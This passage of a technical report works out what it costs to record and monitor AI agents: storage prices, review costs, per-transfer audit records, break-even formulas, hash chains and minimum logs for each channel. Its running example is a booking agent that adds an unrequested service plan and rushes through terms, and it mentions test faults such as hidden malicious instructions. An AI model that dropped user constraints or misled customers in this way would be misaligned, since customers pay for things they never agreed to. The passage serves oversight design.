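An hour of speech at 150 words a minute contains 9,000 words, which take up 54 kilobytes as text at about six bytes a word. Ordinary telephone audio, at 64 kilobits a second, takes up 28.8 megabytes an hour for each speaker, about 530 times as much as the transcript. Screen video at 1 megabit a second takes up 450 megabytes an hour, more than 8,000 times as much as the transcript.

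The table shows the monthly cost of storing a million hours. *A hard drive sits in cold storage for $1 a month* (Rojas, 2026) lists Amazon's rates as $0.023 per gigabyte per month for standard storage and $0.00099 for its cheapest archive. The hourly rates in Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* work out to about $0.020 and $0.0012 a month for the same two tiers.

| A million hours of | Size | Amazon, standard | Amazon, archive | Google, standard | Google, archive |
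|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 54 GB | $1.16 | $0.05 | $1.01 | $0.06 |
| Phone audio, one speaker | 28.8 TB | $617 | $27 | $536 | $32 |
| Screen video | 450 TB | $9,639 | $415 | $8,382 | $503 |

(Both companies bill in binary gigabytes, which are about 7% larger than ordinary ones.)

The heating firm's 10,000 six-minute calls total 1,000 hours a month. If it kept both sides of every call for 90 days, it would have three months of calls stored at any time and pay Amazon about $3.70 a month. Storing the same length of screen video would cost about $29 a month.

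These prices may rise. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AI data centers have driven up demand for storage, and that both hard drives and solid-state drives had doubled in price by September. In November, *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent* (Kovar, 2026) reported increases of up to 40% on one company's hard-drive systems. Cloud customers may not feel the full increase at once. Kannisto (2026), who heads a small provider, says in *Storadera Updates S3 Pricing* that large hard drives more than tripled in price in a year, but his company raised its rate by only 14%. If Amazon doubled its prices, the heating firm would still pay less than $8 a month for its audio.

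Archive storage is cheap only if nobody plays the recordings. Retrieving a file costs about as much as 20 months of storage in Amazon's cheapest archive, and more than 40 months in Google's. A monitor should therefore check recordings before they go into the archive.

Archiving many small files adds other charges. Google charges $0.05 per thousand files uploaded to its archive. At one screenshot every four seconds, a million hours would produce 900 million files and cost $45,000 to upload. Packing each six-minute session into a single file would cut that to $500. Amazon adds 40 kilobytes of billable data to every archived file, according to AWS's *Amazon S3*. That is about seven times the size of a six-minute transcript.

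### Reading, listening and machine review

Adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute on average, according to Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?*, which combines 190 studies. At that speed, a reviewer would finish the transcript of an hour-long recording in about 38 minutes, compared with an hour to play the audio.

A reviewer can speed up the playback. *A Lingering Question Addressed* notes that people still understand speech well at up to 275 words a minute. Playing an hour of ordinary talk at that rate would take 33 minutes, slightly less than reading it. But the boiler agent read out its terms at 280 words a minute, and the same increase in speed would bring them to more than 500. Faster playback also shortens the pauses that a reviewer may be listening for. The reviewer would have to slow down for the parts that matter most.

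At an illustrative reviewer rate of $30 an hour, reading the transcript of an hour-long call costs about $19 and listening to the call costs $30. Storing both sides of the call for a year costs about 1.5 cents.

Machine review costs less than human review but more than storage. OpenAI charges $0.017 a minute for GPT-Realtime-Whisper, so transcribing an hour of audio again costs $1.02, nearly 70 times as much as storing it for a year. Having a language model read the transcript costs less. A 9,000-word transcript is roughly 12,000 tokens, so at an assumed $3 per million tokens, one reading would cost 3.6 cents, plus the tokens for the model's instructions and its written verdict.

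A monitor that investigates is more expensive to run than one that reads a log once, because every file or page it opens gives the model more text to process. Prices differ widely between models, so an operator has to measure the extra cost on its own sessions.

### A record of each transfer inside the agent

Some gaps in a text log are very easy to fill. Suppose the woman told the boiler agent at the start that she wanted no extras. When a session gets too long for the model, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, which might leave out her request. A log of tool calls would show the agent booking the service with the plan included, but not that the agent no longer had her instruction.

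Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite an experiment in which summaries of this kind preserved only 17% of users' constraints on average. Their own design, published in November 2026, has the harness write a short record whenever information moves into, out of or within the agent. It covers eight kinds of transfer:

- The agent receives a web page, a file or a tool's output.
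- The harness assembles the model's input from instructions, files and memories.
- The harness summarizes older messages.
- The agent saves something to long-term memory.
- The harness merges saved memories.
- The agent takes an action.
- The harness undoes steps and restores an earlier state.
- The agent hands part of the task to another agent.

Each record includes the time, who or what acted, the approval that allowed the action and how many times the agent has used that approval. It also identifies what went into the transfer and what came out, and labels how trustworthy and sensitive each piece is. An auditor can follow these inputs and outputs backwards from a bad action to the web page or lost instruction that led to it.

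Shah and Kathrotia measured record size and delay over 20,000 transfers. The records averaged 524 bytes, so a task with a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte. For seven of the eight kinds, writing the record and running simple checks delayed the agent by a median of 12 to 22 microseconds. Summaries took 82 microseconds because the software compared the text before and after.

Unlike the other channels, screenshots need a lot of storage, hundreds of megabytes or more for a thousand full images. If a command's output is missing from the log, the harness can often fetch it again, but a web page may have changed by then, so an auditor needs the original screenshot.

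Shah and Kathrotia tested the design on 240 multi-step runs. Half were harmless, and the other half contained six kinds of planted fault, with 20 runs of each. The faults included a dropped user constraint, an approval reused after an undo, and a malicious instruction hidden in something the agent read. The table compares their records with two ordinary kinds of log.

| Log | Recall | False alarm rate | Faults traced to the right step |
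|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard OpenTelemetry traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Transfer records, simple checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The gap between 16.7% and 98.3% is probably much wider than an operator would find in practice, because Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the logger. They planted faults in the transfers that their records cover, so the records contained the fields needed to catch them. The tool-call log's score also depends on the choice of faults. It caught 20 of the 120 faulty runs, and would have done much better if most of the faults had involved an obviously forbidden command.

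The test shows that small records can hold enough evidence to trace these failures, but it gives little indication of how often they happen. Although none of the 120 harmless runs triggered a false alarm, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 2.5%. The runs did not use live production systems or graphical interfaces, and the design does not cover the sound of a voice.

The simple checks need no language model and caught 110 of the 120 faults. Adding a model caught eight more, mostly cases where a summary had reworded a constraint and lost its meaning. An operator could reasonably start with the simple checks.

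Dropping the links between records to save money would be a mistake. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes these links as the most expensive part of a log to record and search at scale. But when Shah and Kathrotia removed the links between inputs and outputs, the share of faults they could trace to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

### When a channel is worth recording

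An operator can compare the harm that a new record would help it avoid with everything the record costs. It should record a channel if

N × h × Δr × L > S + R + F + P

- N is the number of sessions in a month.
- h is the harm rate, the share of sessions in which harm occurs.
- Δr is the added recall, the extra share of harms that the monitor catches with the new record.
- L is the average loss avoided by catching one harm.
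- S, R, F and P are the monthly costs of storage, review, false alarms and privacy.

The left side is the expected saving. If 10,000 sessions include 20 harms, and a new record lets the monitor catch 14 of them (70%) that it would otherwise have missed, then at $60 per harm the record saves $840.

The table shows three options for the heating firm. In the browser option, a program saves a copy of the customer's account before and after each booking, and a language model checks whether the customer asked for every change. In one phone option, a model listens to every call. In the other, a program measures how fast the agent read the terms, and a person listens to the calls where the agent hurried.

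The inputs are illustrative. The browser agent's added recall of 70% is close to the gap between inspecting the state (95%) and reading the trajectory (23%) that Setia and colleagues found in browser tasks. The listening model's 59% recall and 28% false alarm rate are Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates for detecting one-word frustration, used again as a stand-in. Human review costs $30 an hour, and a person takes two minutes to check a flagged booking or four to check a flagged call.

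| Per month | Browser agent, account before and after | Phone agent, model listens to every call | Phone agent, pace check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harm rate | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Added recall | 70% | 59% | 50% |
| Loss avoided per harm caught | $60 | $40 | $40 |
| **Expected saving** | **$840** | **$1,180** | **$1,000** |
| Storage | Under $1 | $4 | $4 |
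| Review | $214 | $1,079 | $50 |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 28% | 1% |
| False alarm cost | $100 | $5,572 | $199 |
| Privacy | $100 | $300 | $300 |
| **Total cost** | **$414** | **$6,955** | **$553** |

(Review covers running the model, at 2 cents a booking or $1.02 an hour of audio, and confirming the real harms it flags.)

On these numbers, the firm should save the account changes and use the pace check, but it shouldn't have a model listen to every call. Storing the audio costs $4 with either phone option, but the model would raise so many false alarms that a person would have to check nearly 2,800 harmless calls a month.

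For the browser agent, the option also stops paying for itself if the monitor wrongly flags more than about 5% of harmless bookings. In the browser experiment, the state judge raised no false alarms on the 27 harmless sessions where it gave a verdict, but with so few sessions its true false alarm rate could still be about 10%. It left about as many harmless sessions undecided. If the firm's monitor left a similar share of bookings undecided and a person had to check each one, the checks would cost about $5,000 a month. A firm that can query its own booking system should have far fewer undecided cases, since it can easily list the account changes.

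The harm rate matters just as much, and the firm probably doesn't know it. The browser option breaks even at about one harmful booking in a thousand. To be reasonably sure the rate is below that, a person would have to check about 3,000 random bookings and find no harm, which would cost $3,000 at two minutes each. Running the comparison for a month or two and counting the confirmed harms would be cheaper.

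The loss per harm depends on what the agent does. Having a model listen to every call would be worthwhile if each harm caught avoided a loss of more than about $236. A loss of that size is implausibly high for a missed $40 fee, but low for an emergency call that the agent wrongly treats as routine.

It also depends on whose loss the operator counts. An unwanted service plan costs the customer $15 a month and earns the heating firm $15 a month. A firm that counted only its own money might conclude that finding these plans would make it worse off. For oversight, L has to include customers' losses.

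Privacy is the hardest cost to estimate, and the figures in the table are close to placeholders. Where the law requires consent, the firm has to obtain it before making this calculation. It can lower the remaining cost by limiting which records each person can open. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests that customers should see only the actions that involve them, while auditors should also see the software versions, permissions and overrides.

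A recording can be worth keeping even if nobody checks it routinely. If the heating firm stored its audio and played a call only when a customer complained, the costs would be storage, privacy and a few minutes of listening per complaint, with no false alarms from a monitor. If 50 customers a month disputed what the agent told them, and playing the call saved $10 of staff time each, the audio would save $500 against a cost of about $400. Storing a channel and monitoring it are therefore separate decisions, and the firm can afford to store far more than it monitors.

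### Saving only the moments around important actions

An operator can use less storage and capture less private information by recording less. For example, it can save a browser agent's screenshots only around consequential actions, such as paying, deleting a file or sending a message. If a six-minute booking includes two of these actions, saving an image before and after each one produces 4 screenshots instead of 90.

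This works if the evidence is on the screen at that moment. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents on tasks in which the harm becomes apparent only when someone combines several pages. In one task, a fact on one page about a guest named Mei makes it harmful to book her into a 40 °C session listed on another. Annotators who received single pages flagged 2 of 144 from the harmful versions and 3 of 144 from the harmless ones. A reviewer with only the final booking page would almost certainly miss the problem.

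The remedy is to keep the text of every page the agent opened, along with the few full screenshots. Text takes little storage, and *SEAM* logs whether the page with the crucial fact reached the agent. This record distinguishes an agent that never received the fact from one that received it and made the booking anyway.

Recording by action also misses harms that result from what an agent doesn't do. The boiler agent never clicked the box for the service plan, so nothing would have triggered a screenshot of it. Someone also has to decide in advance which actions count as consequential, and a rule that covers the "Pay" button may miss a "Continue" button that also places an order.

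### Cropped images and changed regions

Shah and Kathrotia suggest saving only part of each screenshot, or only the pixels that changed since the last one. A crop around the clicked button is small and leaves out other customers' names, but it also omits everything else on the page, including a price or a condition a few lines down. It is safer to cover known private areas, such as the card field, and keep the rest.

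Saving only the changes removes less evidence, because software can rebuild each screen from an earlier full image and the changes since then. If that image is lost or damaged, the software can't rebuild the later screens, so it should save a new full image regularly.

Software that ignores changes to less than 1% of the pixels, like the sampling layer that Li and Shi built, would skip most small events. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 1% is an area of about 144 by 144 pixels, while ticking a box 20 pixels wide changes at most 0.02%. For an audit, the software could use a lower threshold near buttons, boxes and prices.

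### Keeping everything briefly and some sessions longer

Another approach is to keep every recording for a short time and only selected ones for longer. Suppose the heating firm keeps all its audio for a month, then keeps only the 2% of calls that a transcript monitor flagged and a random 2% of the rest until they are a year old. At any time it would store about 1,440 hours of calls instead of 12,000, a reduction of 88%.

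The firm would lose most recordings of harms that customers notice late. If the monitor catches 60% of a kind of harm, about 61% of those recordings would survive beyond the first month. If the monitor has a blind spot for the harm, such as a rushed mention of a fee, only about 4% would survive. The length of the initial retention period therefore matters more than the rules for keeping flagged calls. Extending that period to 90 days would cost only a few dollars more.

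Amazon's cheapest archive costs less than its standard storage even for a recording that a firm deletes after a month, unless the firm needs to retrieve it. Amazon charges for at least 180 days in the archive, even if the customer deletes the file sooner. That minimum comes to about $0.006 per gigabyte, while a month of standard storage costs $0.023. Retrieving the file costs about $0.02 per gigabyte, which removes the saving.

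### What a hash can prove

A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. SHA-256, the method Shah and Kathrotia use, produces 32 bytes for a file of any size, and changing a single pixel of a screenshot produces a different code. If the firm stores the hash safely when it makes a recording, an auditor can later recompute it and check whether the file has been altered.

A hash chain extends this to a whole log. Each new hash covers both the new record and the previous hash:

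hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) links records in a hash chain to show the order of an agent's actions and reveal tampering. If someone changes or removes record 50, the hashes from that point on no longer match. But someone could still delete the last ten records without breaking the rest of the chain. To guard against this, the system can publish a hash on a public ledger, where the operator can't quietly replace it.

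A hash cannot restore a deleted file. If the heating firm kept only the hash of its booking-page screenshot, nobody could use those 32 bytes to recover the image of the ticked box. Comparing the hash with that of the customer's own screenshot wouldn't help either, because a second image of the same page would almost certainly have a different hash.

This limits a common suggestion for protecting privacy. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes logging hashes of an agent's inputs and outputs instead of the content, and argues that this preserves the ability to audit. That is true only if someone else still has an identical copy of the content, such as the PDF of the terms that the firm emailed to the customer. Hashes also hide short values poorly. A box is either ticked or not, so anyone can hash both values and see which one matches. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes for identifiers,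 because an outsider can't test these without the secret key. They keep full text in a restricted store if a reviewer may need it.

A hash also cannot prove that a log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) treats integrity and completeness as separate requirements, and proposes checking a log for completeness against a record that the agent does not write. The heating firm could compare its recordings with the phone company's list of calls. If the phone company lists 10,000 calls and the firm has 9,960 recordings, 40 are missing, even if the hashes of the other 9,960 are all correct.

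### A minimum record for each channel

The table gives a starting point for an operator like the heating firm, whose agent talks to customers and acts on their accounts. An agent that handles emergencies or large payments would justify more recording.

| Channel | Minimum record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Words | The full transcript, with interrupted replies marked, and a record of each transfer inside the agent | Text is cheap to store and search, and transfer records can show when the agent lost an instruction |
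| Sound of the voice | Both sides of the call on separate tracks, kept for about 90 days | A transcript can't show a rushed fee or settle a dispute about a misheard word |
| Video | The slides and clips shown, the avatar's identity and settings, and the times they appeared | An auditor can check these against definite right answers without storing full video |
| Screen actions | The name of each element clicked, the text of each page opened, screenshots around consequential actions, and the account or files before and after | The state shows what changed, and the pages show what the agent had to go on |
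| Timing | When speech started and stopped, when each approval request appeared and was answered, and an approval number attached to the action | These show whether a person had time to respond and whether approval came before the action |
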